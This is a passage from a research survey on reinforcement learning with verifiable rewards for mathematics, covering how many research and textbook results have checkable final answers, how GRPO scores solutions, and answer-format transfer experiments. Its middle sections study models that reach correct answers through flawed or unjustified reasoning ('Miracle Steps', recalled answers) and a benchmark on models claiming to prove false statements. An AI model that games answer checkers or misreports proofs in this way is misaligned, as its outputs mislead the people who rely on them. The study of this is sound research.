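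When problems are generated automatically, one checker can serve many of them, which reduces the work per problem. *RLVE* (2025) provides 400 training environments that work this way. In one, the task is to find an indefinite integral, which has infinitely many correct answers because any constant can be added. A program can check any of them by differentiating. But the variety is limited to the types of problem that someone has programmed, and in olympiad constructions the conditions to check are often unrelated from one problem to the next.

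### How much of the loss is avoidable

The 4.5% estimate suggests that competition datasets lose far fewer constructions than proofs, since Big-Math's proof filter alone matched 20% of the olympiad problems. The true share of constructions is probably higher than 4.5%, because Balunović and colleagues rejected easy constructions and generally avoided those whose answer is a single whole number.

The main obstacle for the constructions themselves is the convention of storing one answer. In *MathConstruct*, 56 of the 121 problems ask for any object that meets the conditions, so a property check grades them completely. The other 65 originally asked for all such objects, infinitely many, or the best one. A property check can grade the construction in these problems but not the accompanying proof. This split can't be applied to mathematics as a whole, because the team chose problems that are practical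 to check. Verification is a much larger part of the difficulty with bounds.

The single-answer convention can also do harm when a problem stays in the dataset. Big-Math's form filters don't check for construction problems, so one with a single boxed answer can get through. The solve-rate filter would then favour construction problems for which models produce the stored object, perhaps because it is the smallest or best-known example. During training, the model would be rewarded for that object but not for equally correct alternatives. This follows from how the filters work, but nobody has published a count of such problems.

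Some newer work keeps the convention of unique answers even when programs generate the problems. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) requires each environment to have a unique output and compares the model's answer with it. Uniqueness is convenient because the method joins environments together, and a single output is easy to pass to the next step. *ReSyn* (2026) instead pairs each question with its own checking function, which can reward any correct answer.

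## How much research and textbook mathematics has a checkable final answer

Competition problems often have short answers even before filtering, but researchers have no particular reason to state their results as a number or a formula. The most direct evidence on how often they do comes from RealMath, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that keeps only theorems with one exact answer. The benchmark is meant for testing rather than training, but its restriction is much the same as in RLVR datasets, and Zhang and colleagues counted what remained after each stage of filtering.

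### RealMath's count

Zhang and colleagues retrieved about 4,000 mathematics papers from May to September 2022 and extracted the theorems. They used the language model o3-mini to select theorems with a single exact answer and turn them into questions. They then used it to remove questions whose answers were easy to guess or appeared in the text given to the solver.

| Stage | Number | Share of theorems |
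|---|---|---|
| Papers with usable source files | 3,922 | |
| Theorems found | 14,747 | 100% |
| Theorems with a single exact answer | 407 | 2.8% |
| Questions written | 401 | 2.7% |
| Questions left after removing trivial ones | 280 | 1.9% |

The full run also covered December 2024 to March 2025. The team read the resulting questions and removed 35 (about 5%) that lacked a unique answer, leaving 633 questions from more than 9,000 papers.

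Both the first batch and the full run produced about seven questions per 100 papers. One paper can supply several questions, so at least 92% of the papers in the first batch supplied none. The rates of seven per 100 papers and 1.9% of theorems are both based on the same 280 questions.

Neither figure shows how much mathematical work leads to a checkable answer. A formula may take one page to derive or fifty.

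Even a small share of the literature can supply many questions. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv hosts more than 690,000 mathematics papers. At RealMath's rate, those papers would yield about 48,000 questions, roughly the size of *AceReason-Nemotron*'s mathematics dataset.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 500 of their questions and found no significant improvement on the other 133. This is weak evidence about whether such questions would make good training data for reinforcement learning, because the sample was small and the training was ordinary fine-tuning.

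### A theorem that converts and two that don't

A theorem about Peisert graphs is easy to convert into a question. These graphs are networks whose q points are the elements of a finite field, where q = p^(2t) and p is a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The theorem gives the number of triangles as q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48. The question asks for this number as a function of q, and the formula is the reference answer.

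A question from a research paper can still be easy. A solver who knows two standard facts about Peisert graphs can count their triangles in one line. A Peisert graph has q points, each with (q − 1)/2 neighbours, and any two neighbouring points have (q − 5)/4 neighbours in common. Multiplying these three numbers counts every triangle six times, so the graph has q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48 triangles.

Zhang and colleagues also published two theorems that their pipeline rejected. In the first, a quantity Γ(X) is below 1/2 for every uniformly convex Banach space X, a type of vector space whose unit ball is round in a precise sense. As with other inequalities, weaker bounds such as Γ(X) < 1 are also true, so there is no single correct answer to check against.

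The second theorem is about convex bodies in any number of dimensions. In the plane, it guarantees that some linear map turns any given convex shape into one whose squared perimeter is at most 12√3 times its area, which is the ratio for an equilateral triangle. Zhang and colleagues rejected it as a non-constructive existence theorem because it doesn't specify the map.

A dataset builder could still have turned this theorem into a question with one answer by asking for the smallest constant that works for every shape, as IneqMath does with textbook inequalities. The answer would be 12√3. No smaller constant works for triangles, because linear maps turn triangles into triangles and the equilateral triangle has the smallest ratio of all triangles. The solver would not have to prove the theorem, but the same is true of the Peisert question.

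Conversion can also change a theorem's meaning. In the example that introduces RealMath, the original theorem counts permutations of the numbers 1 to n that meet three conditions. They must contain no three numbers in increasing order from left to right, be centrosymmetric, and be "shallow", a technical condition on how far the numbers move. For even n, there are n²/4 + 1 such permutations.

The question printed beside the theorem omits the word "shallow". For n = 4 the formula gives 5, but six permutations fit the question as worded: 2143, 2413, 3142, 3412, 4231 and 4321. A solver who answered the printed question correctly would get no credit. The omission may be a slip in the introduction rather than in the dataset, but a check for a unique answer can miss this kind of error because the altered question also has a unique answer.

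### Which way RealMath's choices push the estimate

The 2.8% figure depends heavily on o3-mini, which was instructed to be very strict and to reject a theorem if there was any ambiguity. The team's manual review removed unsuitable questions the model had accepted, but it couldn't recover suitable theorems the model had rejected.

Even a low rate of wrong rejections would matter, because the model rejected 14,340 theorems and accepted only 407. If 2% of the rejected theorems had a single exact answer, the true share would be 4.7% rather than 2.8%. If 5% did, it would be 7.6%. Reading 300 rejected theorems chosen at random would help estimate the rate of wrong rejections, and finding no mistakes would put it below about 1%.

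The estimate also depends on the rules. The table compares RealMath's figure with the share of theorems that could yield a standalone question for a rule-based checker.

| RealMath's choice | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Rejects all inequalities, even those with a best possible constant | Too low |
| Rejects approximate formulas, even when the leading term is exact | Too low |
| Rejects results that hold exactly when n ≥ x, although x is a single number | Too low |
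| Rejects theorems that identify one structure with another | Too low |
| Turns "there is a unique solution" into a question with the answer 1 | Too high |
| Turns an identity X = Y into a question about X − Y, with the answer 0 | Too high |
| Gives the solver the whole paper up to the theorem | Too high |
| Has GPT-4o judge whether answers are equivalent | Too high |

The rule on approximations excludes results such as the prime number theorem. In that theorem, the number of primes up to x is approximately x/ln x, meaning that the ratio of the two tends to 1 as x grows. A program could often compare two formulas of this kind by calculating the limit of their ratio, but o3-mini was instructed to reject any theorem with an approximation.

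The rule on identifying structures probably affects algebra and topology most. Many results in these subjects are calculations of a group attached to some object. For example, the fundamental group of a torus, which describes the loops on its surface, is Z × Z. The answer is short and only one group is correct, but a checker would have to recognise other descriptions of the same group.

The rules on unique solutions and identities have the opposite effect, because they create a numerical answer for a theorem whose content is a proof. A model can guess 0 or 1 without doing any mathematics. The later filter for guessable answers may have removed many of these questions, since it removed 30% of the questions it reviewed.

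RealMath gives the solver the paper's preceding text, which makes its questions less suitable for ordinary training sets, where each problem has to make sense alone. On the benchmark's computer science questions, removing this text lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 42.3% to 21.6%. Some questions used notation that only the paper explained, while others were too hard without the paper's earlier results.

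RealMath's figure probably underestimates how many theorems could supply a checkable question, because bounds are common in research and many of them have a best possible constant that someone could ask for. It is a more convincing estimate of how many theorems already state one exact answer.

RealMath also seems to have left out most of the results in the papers it drew on. Alexander and colleagues extracted 9.2 million results from about 589,000 papers in mathematics and other quantitative fields, or nearly 16 per paper. Only 31% of these, about five per paper, were labelled as theorems. The rest were lemmas, propositions and corollaries.

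RealMath found 3.8 theorems per paper, so it probably counted only results labeled "theorem". Including lemmas might lower the share with an exact answer, because many lemmas establish a bound or a technical property for a later proof. Corollaries might raise it, because they often apply a general theorem to a particular case.

### Which subjects supply the exact answers

RealMath gives direct evidence that selecting for exact answers coincides with a change in the mix of subjects. In the 2022 papers, combinatorics became increasingly dominant in the later stages of the pipeline. It accounts for 28.9% of the subject tags on the final questions, while partial differential equations account for 1.1%.

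Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why combinatorics and number theory are common: more papers, more theorems per paper, and a larger fraction of theorems with a fixed answer. Only the third is selection by the form of the answer, because the first two would make these subjects common even if every theorem had a checkable answer.

Number theory makes up more than 20% of the questions according to the main text, but 10.2% according to the breakdown for 2022. The two figures may have different denominators. The percentages in the breakdown are probably shares of all tags rather than of questions, because the 20 largest categories add up to only 92% even though a paper can have several tags. The papers from 2024 and 2025 may also have contained more number theory than those from 2022.

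### Questions taken only from abstracts

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform for testing language models on mathematics, and its ArXivMath benchmark. ArXivMath questions are drawn only from the abstracts of recent papers, so that each is self-contained and concerns one of the paper's central results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reads each abstract and writes a question if the abstract supports one with a single, unambiguous answer that a program can check. Otherwise, it rejects the abstract.

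This produces about 200 candidate questions a month. Gemini then discards questions that depend on the rest of the paper, adds missing assumptions, and looks for answers that a solver could infer from earlier work. It also rejects papers that disclose the use of AI and checks that the authors have published in the field. Finally, a person removes any question that seems doubtful, trivial or uninteresting, leaving about 30 a month.

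The 15% survival rate is not comparable with RealMath's 1.9% because it is a share of the questions Gemini had already written, and many of the later losses have nothing to do with the form of the answer. For example, a theorem with an exact answer would still be excluded if its authors had used AI to help write the paper.

Calculating a comparable rate for ArXivMath requires the number of abstracts that Gemini read, but *Beyond Benchmarks* mentions only that arXiv receives thousands of papers a month. If Gemini read 3,000 abstracts, the 200 candidates would be about seven per 100 papers, and the 30 final questions would be one per 100. RealMath found ten theorems with an exact answer per 100 papers and kept seven questions. With 3,000 abstracts, the two pipelines' initial rates would therefore be broadly similar, but ArXivMath's later checks would be much stricter.

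MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark tests whether models will claim to prove false statements. To create these, Gemini extracts a true statement from an abstract and changes it into a plausible false one. The statement doesn't need a final answer, yet this process produces only about 300 candidates a month. Requiring an exact answer leaves two-thirds as many.

This suggests that many abstracts yield no question for reasons other than the lack of an exact answer. They may be too vague, or their results may need too much explanation. But the comparison is rough, because each benchmark has its own instructions for choosing candidates, and a plausible false version of a result may be just as hard to find as an exact answer.

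### Whether computable results are pervasive

*EternalMath* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict RealMath. Ma and colleagues say that constructive or computable results are pervasive across mathematics, well beyond the subjects usually considered computational. They produced 891 problem templates from about 400 recent papers, or 2.2 per paper, about 30 times RealMath's yield.

Most of this gap could come from paper selection. Ma and colleagues favoured papers with explicit quantitative results and excluded purely qualitative existence proofs, whereas RealMath started with papers from a given period regardless of content. A high yield from papers chosen for their quantitative results doesn't show how common such papers are.

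The subjects that supply problems also differ. The table gives each subject's share of the labels in the two breakdowns. For RealMath, the shares come from the 2022 papers.

| Subject | RealMath | EternalMath |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 28.9% | 9.8% |
| Number theory | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Algebraic geometry | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Group theory | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| Functional analysis | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Partial differential equations | 1.1% | 11.9% |

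Ma and colleagues organised their papers by field and can choose which fields to draw on, so their mix of fields partly reflects their own choices. The mix still supports the claim that computable results exist in many subjects. This is consistent with RealMath's finding that few theorems in an unselected batch of papers have an exact answer, because such results can occur in every subject and still be uncommon in all of them.

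The two projects also derive questions from theorems in different ways. RealMath's instructions require each question to match the theorem's exact scope, without generalising, weakening or strengthening it. EternalMath turns a theorem into a template with parameters, then uses a program to fill in values and calculate the answer.

In the worked example, the theorem gives the energy of a graph, meaning the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The graph's points are all orderings of n objects, where n is prime, and two orderings are joined if a single cycle through all n objects turns one into the other. The energy is 2^(n−1) × (n − 1)!. The template sets n to 181, so the reference answer is 2^180 × 180!, a number with 384 digits.

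RealMath could have used this theorem too, by asking for the general formula. The projects differ more over theorems without a formula. One example that RealMath's instructions reject is the Chinese remainder theorem, which in its abstract form is an isomorphism between two structures. A template could turn it into a problem, such as finding the smallest positive number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5.

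The answer is 8, which any checker can confirm. But a solver can find it by trying the numbers in turn, without knowing the theorem or why a solution always exists. Counting such questions makes much more mathematics checkable, but each one tests a single case instead of the general claim.

Ma and colleagues try to prevent this problem. Their instructions forbid questions that a solver can answer by substituting numbers into a formula from the paper, and they require several steps of reasoning. But their published solution to the graph problem identifies the graph, quotes the theorem's formula and substitutes n. A solver who already knows the formula has to do little more than recognise the graph, though others would have to derive the formula.

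They also instruct the model that writes the templates to avoid proof problems and to filter out purely theoretical sections. They acknowledge that their method may underrepresent abstract areas where a program can't directly verify results, which is compatible with RealMath's low share.

In an audit of 100 generated problems, experts solved each problem and found that 98% met the audit's standards. This is good evidence that the answers are usually correct, but the audit did not measure how often papers contain suitable theorems. Running both pipelines on the same random sample of papers would show how much of the gap in yield comes from selecting papers and how much from allowing derived questions.

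### Textbooks

None of these studies measures what share of textbook exercises have a checkable final answer. The closest evidence comes from preselected collections, so it can show that certain kinds of exercise exist but not how common they are.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested models on hard-to-verify answers using problems from the TextBookReasoning dataset, after finding that a rule-based checker worked relatively well on HardVerify-Math. They used a language model, not a rule-based checker, to grade the answers to the textbook problems. A textbook problem can therefore have a reference answer and still be unsuitable for the simplest training pipelines.

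Any estimate of the share of problems with checkable answers would also depend on the checker. On HardVerify-Math, Tao and colleagues found that VERL's basic checker recognised 10.1% of correct answers, the Math-Verify library 38.6%, and a version of Math-Verify included in VERL 68.4%. These problems are unusually hard to grade, so the differences would probably be smaller for ordinary exercises, but a dataset builder using the weakest checker would still find fewer usable problems in the same book.

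Two datasets that include questions from Mathematics Stack Exchange, where students often ask about coursework, are poor guides to how much textbook mathematics has a checkable final answer. RealMath includes 542 questions from the site, but Zhang and colleagues searched for tags such as limits and definite integrals because they expected those questions to have clear numerical answers. As a result, 53% of the questions have the integration tag and 44% the limits tag. DeepMath-103K draws mostly on the same site, but its filters also selected for difficulty.

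The share of exercises with a checkable answer probably varies greatly between textbooks. A first calculus course has many exercises that ask for a derivative, an integral or a limit, whereas courses in abstract algebra and analysis usually ask for more proofs. If so, an average across textbooks would depend mostly on which courses were sampled.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one problem. Suppose an abstract algebra exercise has three parts. The first is to find the numbers that have a multiplicative inverse modulo 12, and the answer is 1, 5, 7 and 11. The second is to prove that, for any modulus, the numbers with inverses form a group under multiplication. The third is to find another modulus for which this group isn't cyclic.

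Big-Math's rules would remove the whole exercise because it has several parts, so it would add 0 to the count of checkable exercises. If its parts were counted separately, it would add 1/3, because one of the three has a single answer to compare, or 2/3 if a property check were also used to grade the third part. Anyone publishing a figure for the checkable share would therefore need to say how they counted exercises with several parts.

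Classifying results from textbooks and reference works by type of answer would be fairly cheap. The corpus built by Alexander and colleagues includes 38,974 statements from seven such sources, among them ProofWiki and the Stacks Project, a large online reference work on algebraic geometry. They spent about $4,000 to have a language model describe all 9.2 million results in the corpus, so classifying these statements should cost far less. Exercises would need a separate collection, preferably one that includes every exercise in each book, with or without a printed answer.

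## What a final-answer reward leaves unrewarded

Filters select the training problems and checkers grade the answers, but what a model learns also depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the dominant algorithm in RLVR.

### How GRPO scores a group of solutions

The model writes a group of G solutions to each problem, and the checker gives solution i a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each solution:

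Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A positive advantage makes a solution more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size.

In the problem about Turbo the snail, a full solution needs one argument that the constant 1/2 works and another that no larger constant does. Suppose a model writes eight solutions. One gives both arguments, one gives the first and assumes the second, and six reach wrong answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

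| Solution | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both arguments, answer 1/2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| First argument only, answer 1/2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Each of the six wrong answers | 0 | −0.58 |

Rewarding only the final answer reinforces the complete and incomplete solutions equally. If the grader rewarded only the complete solution, that solution would have an advantage of +2.65 and the incomplete one −0.38. The final-answer reward therefore also reinforces the complete solution about a third less than a reward for completeness would.

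Each token of the incomplete solution may even have more influence than each token of the complete one. The original GRPO averages each solution's contribution over its length, so if the incomplete solution is a third as long, each of its tokens counts three times as much. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group, which removes this difference.

The reward also treats all wrong answers alike. A solution that gives both arguments but miscopies the answer in its last line scores −0.58, the same as a blind guess. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of incorrect solutions to DAPO problems contained reasoning that led toward the right answer. Training makes that reasoning less likely along with the mistakes.

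### Missing problems and unrewarded arguments

Restricting training to final answers can leave a skill untrained in two ways. First, GRPO averages its updates over the problems in the dataset, so an excluded problem supplies no gradient. The model may still get better or worse at such problems, but only as a side effect of training on others. Second, the gradient from a retained problem depends on the answer, not on the argument.

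These effects need different remedies, and adding more final-answer problems would address neither. Grading the reasoning on retained problems would address the second effect but wouldn't bring back the excluded problems.

| Skill | Effect of excluding problems | Effect of rewarding only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying every case | Removes proofs that consist of checking cases | Lets a solution skip any case that doesn't change the answer |
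| Proving existence or impossibility | Removes problems that ask for a proof that an object exists, or that none does | Rewards a maximum value without an example that reaches it or a proof that nothing exceeds it |
| Choosing what to prove | Removes open-ended problems, so every remaining problem states its goal | Gives no credit for a useful intermediate result if the final answer is wrong |
| Recognising a false statement | Removes "prove or disprove" questions, as proofs or as yes/no questions | Gives no reward for challenging the question, because nearly every retained problem has a stored answer |

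The table lists skills that training could neglect, inferred from how the training works. The problems kept in the dataset still exercise some of these skills. In a counting problem, for example, missing a case usually changes the total, so the model loses the reward. But in a problem that asks for a maximum, leaving out half the argument often doesn't change the answer. A final-answer reward therefore probably leaves more of the reasoning unrewarded in maximum and minimum problems than in counting problems.

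### How often flawed reasoning reaches the right answer

Estimates of the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning range from about a fifth to a half, depending on the models, the problems and what counts as a flaw. The highest estimate comes from *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which mathematics graduate students assessed solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with answer-based rewards. The models answered 117 of 146 competition problems correctly, but only 49.6% of those answers had sound reasoning, and none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did.

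A single unjustified step made a whole solution count as unsound, so many of the failures may be gaps in justification rather than false claims. Guo and colleagues also use the figure 57.7% inconsistently. In their introduction, it is the share of solutions with flaws in a sample from the OpenMathReasoning dataset, but in their results table it is the share of correct answers in that sample with sound reasoning. The table is probably right, because its figures for the three problem sources are consistent with the overall 49.6%.

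In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the language model Qwen3-32B to judge correct answers from three models and found flaws in 20–40% of them. They also found that many smaller judges were too critical, flagging issues as minor as an unsimplified fraction.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted 131 flaws in solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In 21 cases, which they call Miracle Steps, the correct result appeared after steps that didn't lead to it.

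One of their examples asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a complicated equation. The model tries two pairs that fail, then writes down the correct one, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, and checks it only for n = 1. It tries to rule out other pairs with a calculation that wrongly replaces f(f(n)) with n². A full solution has to prove that no other pair works, but the model can earn the whole reward without that proof.

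The model may recall some of these answers from memory. When Mang and colleagues made it answer without any working, the correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 33–73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer about 6% of the time. The correct answer was among the model's top 64 for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws, which suggests that the model sometimes recalls an answer and attaches it to a failed derivation.

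Stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, though less often. Mang and colleagues tested several on 32 questions that the smaller model had answered correctly only in this way. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Because the questions were selected for flawed solutions, these rates are probably higher than they would be on other questions.

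The largest count comes from grade-school problems. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. Of these solutions, 46,836 had the correct answer. Programs then recalculated their arithmetic, checked for quantities whose values changed inconsistently, and applied rules such as a ban on negative numbers of people. These checks rejected 15,853 of the correct-answer solutions, or about 34%.

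The paper reports these totals inconsistently, though the errors hardly affect the result. One sentence puts "30,983 of 46,836" beside the rejection rate, but 30,983 is the number accepted. The acceptance rate is 66.1% in the text and 66.3% in a table, while the counts give 66.2%.

A more important problem is that some of the rejected solutions may not have been flawed. Zhang describes them as lucky guesses, but only 15.9% of the solutions with correct answers failed the arithmetic check, so more than half of the rejected solutions passed it and failed only the cruder rules. One of those rules can flag a quantity that changes by more than 50% between mentions several steps apart. A correct solution could fail if it begins with "there are 20 apples" and later includes "there are 8 apples" because someone ate 12. The arithmetic check can also be too lenient, since a solution passes with up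 to a fifth of its readable equations wrong, or with no readable equations.

Zhang checked 100 rejected solutions by hand and estimated that 1.8–3.5% were wrongly rejected, depending on the training method. It's unclear what these are percentages of, since shares of 100 solutions would be whole percentages. The estimates come from the fifth round of training, when the methods produced between 38,200 and 52,100 correct answers, while the 34% comes from the first round. The audit therefore doesn't show how many of the 15,853 rejected solutions were flawed.

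*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* tests reasoning indirectly by having a model restart from the first 90% of the reasoning in a correct solution and write a new ending. Some of the new endings are wrong, and the outcome is less certain for short solutions. Even a perfect answer checker would have given the original solutions full reward, although the first 90% of their reasoning did not always lead to the correct answer.

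### Why answer rewards can still favour valid reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) argues that rewarding correct answers still promotes valid reasoning, because valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let p be the probability that a solution's reasoning is valid, α the probability that valid reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the probability that flawed reasoning does.

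The argument assumes that α is greater than β, that the group contains both right and wrong answers, and that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their true values, μ and σ.

The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. Solutions with valid reasoning have an average reward of α, so their average advantage is (α − μ)/σ. For flawed reasoning it is (β − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

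average advantage of valid reasoning = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

average advantage of flawed reasoning = −p(α − β)/σ

When α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes valid reasoning more likely on average.

In the Turbo example, p is 1/8 and α is 1. One of the seven flawed solutions reaches the right answer, so β is 1/7. The formulas give +1.73 for valid reasoning and −0.25 for flawed reasoning. The −0.25 averages one solution at +1.73 and six at −0.58. Training therefore discourages flawed reasoning overall, even though one flawed solution gets the full reward.

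Wen and colleagues developed this argument in response to a puzzling result on the usual measure, Pass@K, which is the probability that at least one of K sampled solutions has the right answer. Earlier studies had found that a base model often catches up with its RLVR-trained version as K grows, which suggested that training only made the model more likely to use reasoning it already had.

Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's correct answers were lucky. In one of their examples, it sets up some formulas for a problem about a tetrahedron, writes "After calculating the values", and gives the right answer, 104, without calculating anything. They therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one solution with both the right answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. If G solutions include D that meet both conditions,

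CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Pass@K uses the number of correct answers instead of D. For the eight Turbo solutions and K = 4, Pass@K is 79% and CoT-Pass@K is 50%.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training on DAPO's integer-answer problems. An 8-billion-parameter judge model checked each solution's reasoning three times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, the base model caught up under Pass@K, which checks only final answers. The trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 under CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the base model's training data predates that contest, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

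The gains were less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the base model already solved most problems within a few attempts. Performance did not improve on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that the DAPO training data, made up of math problems with integer answers, was too different from Minerva.

These results depend on the model used as a judge. Tu and colleagues warn that small changes to the judge's setup can shift scores by as much as the gains researchers report, and that a written chain of thought may not reflect how a model arrived at its answer. Wen and colleagues reduced the first risk by repeating each check and reading some difficult cases themselves, but they acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

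### When the argument weakens

The advantage of valid reasoning shrinks as answers become easier to guess. Suppose the Turbo question had a yes/no answer, so that flawed reasoning was right half the time. With p still 1/8, the average advantage of valid reasoning would fall from +1.73 to +0.88, and seven of every nine correct answers would come from flawed reasoning. Excluding multiple-choice questions, as Albalak and colleagues do, removes only some of the questions with guessable answers.

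The assumption that α exceeds β can also fail. If the reference answer is wrong, valid reasoning never reaches it, while flawed reasoning sometimes does, so training favours the flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues mention another exception, in which a bias from the model's earlier training happens to lead to the right answer.

Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't imply that the share of correct answers resting on flawed reasoning will fall. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions reach the correct answer by valid reasoning, 5% reach it by flawed reasoning, and 85% are wrong. The two kinds of correct solution have the same advantage, so in a simple model of training, their probabilities grow by the same factor. If that factor is six, they reach 60% and 30%. Valid reasoning has become much more common, as the theorem predicts, but a third of the correct answers still rest on flawed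 reasoning.

For that share to fall, something else must favour valid solutions. The most plausible candidate is transfer between problems, since a sound method usually works on more problems than a lucky mistake does. The evidence for such a shift is mixed. In a training run by Wen and colleagues, the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose steadily. In one by Ding and colleagues, the share with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% while accuracy improved. Both runs used DAPO problems, but with different base models and judges.

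Ding and colleagues also tried giving flawed solutions the same reward as wrong answers. Scores on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than with answer-only rewards but ended significantly higher. Rewarding flawed solutions may therefore help a weak model early in training but hold it back later.

Some reasoning flaws can also become permanent, because a problem provides no further training signal once every solution in a group has the right answer. Wen and colleagues found that after 180 training steps, their model answered most of the easy training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of the solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

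On very hard problems, valid solutions may be too rare for the averages in the theorem to apply. If 2% of solutions are valid, 85% of groups of eight contain none, and any correct answer in those groups comes from flawed reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examines hard problems on which small models found some correct answers during training but still succeeded less than 10% of the time at the end. These made up 17–30% of the hard problems, depending on the model and dataset. A model judge rated the reasoning behind the correct answers to these problems poorly, and that reasoning hardly improved with training.

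In one example, the task is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are all at least 0. The region is a prism with volume 32. The model describes a flat square, with some corners outside the allowed region, and calculates its area as 256 when it should be 128. It then divides by 8 without justification and gets 32. With the correct area, it would have answered 16 and received no reward.

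Answer-only rewards are probably not the main reason these problems stay unsolved, because fine-tuning on correct solutions from another source didn't close the gap either. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to how the models represent the problems internally. But their results show that a model can keep earning rewards for correct answers even if its reasoning doesn't improve.

This argument does not apply to excluded problems. The theorem compares how often valid and flawed reasoning reach the right final answer, but a proof problem has no separate final answer, so α and β are undefined. An excluded construction problem with a stored answer has an α and a β, but it contributes no gradient because the model never attempts it in training. Even if answer rewards made reasoning valid on every retained problem, the model could learn to write proofs only through transfer from those problems.

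## Experiments that vary the answer format of the training data

Researchers can measure how well training on one answer format transfers to another by training copies of one model on problem sets that differ only in answer format, then giving every copy the same tests. Aggarwal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the Principia problems. Whether the training answers were numbers or mathematical objects made only a modest difference, but training on multiple-choice problems gave clearly worse results.

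### The same topics in three formats

Besides Principia's 248,748 problems with mathematical-object answers, Aggarwal and colleagues generated about 300,000 problems with numerical answers and 350,000 multiple-choice questions with 4, 6 or 10 options. They used the same procedure and the same subject headings, such as sampling theory in communications, for all three sets. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each set separately for at most 1,000 steps of 256 problems, or about 256,000 problems, so the difference in the sets' sizes should matter little.

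The team tested mathematical-object answers on PrincipiaBench, a benchmark it built for the purpose. It tested multiple-choice answers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the mathematics and engineering part of SuperGPQA, which covers many university subjects. It used problems from AIME contests to test numerical answers.

| Training data | PrincipiaBench | SuperGPQA, with options | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
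|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.31 | 20.46 | 18.09 | 12.50 | 10.21 |
| Mathematical objects | 29.66 | 45.53 | 43.56 | 22.71 | 23.96 |
| Numbers | 27.34 | 46.10 | 43.50 | 26.98 | 23.75 |
| Multiple choice | 24.96 | 34.74 | 29.29 | 17.71 | 19.79 |

Training on mathematical objects, such as matrices and intervals, raised the PrincipiaBench score by 18.4 points. Training only on numbers raised it by 16.0 points, or 87% as much, without any practice in writing such objects. Transfer in the other direction was about as strong. Averaged over the two AIME contests, training on mathematical objects gave 86% of the improvement from training on numbers.

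Each of these two formats did best on its own kind of test, but only by a little. The gap on PrincipiaBench is 2.3 points. It has the same sign in all four of the benchmark's sources, ranging from 1.3 to 3.6 points, so it probably isn't just noise. The AIME evidence is weaker. The 4.3-point gap in 2024 is about 1.3 problems out of 30, and in 2025 the model trained on mathematical objects was slightly ahead. The paper gives one result per format, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

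Aggarwal and colleagues say that training on complex mathematical objects gives "far stronger transfer" than training on numbers or simple expressions. They base this on a comparison between whole datasets. Their format experiment is better controlled and supports a weaker claim, that most of what the model learned from either format was useful for both.

Even this experiment changes more than the format. A problem that asks for a number may be easier than one on the same topic that asks for a general formula. GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reference answers, and it may get numbers right more often than piecewise functions. The validation set used to choose the best checkpoint of each run included 240 Principia problems but no AIME problems, which could slightly favour the model trained on mathematical objects.

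### What PrincipiaBench covers

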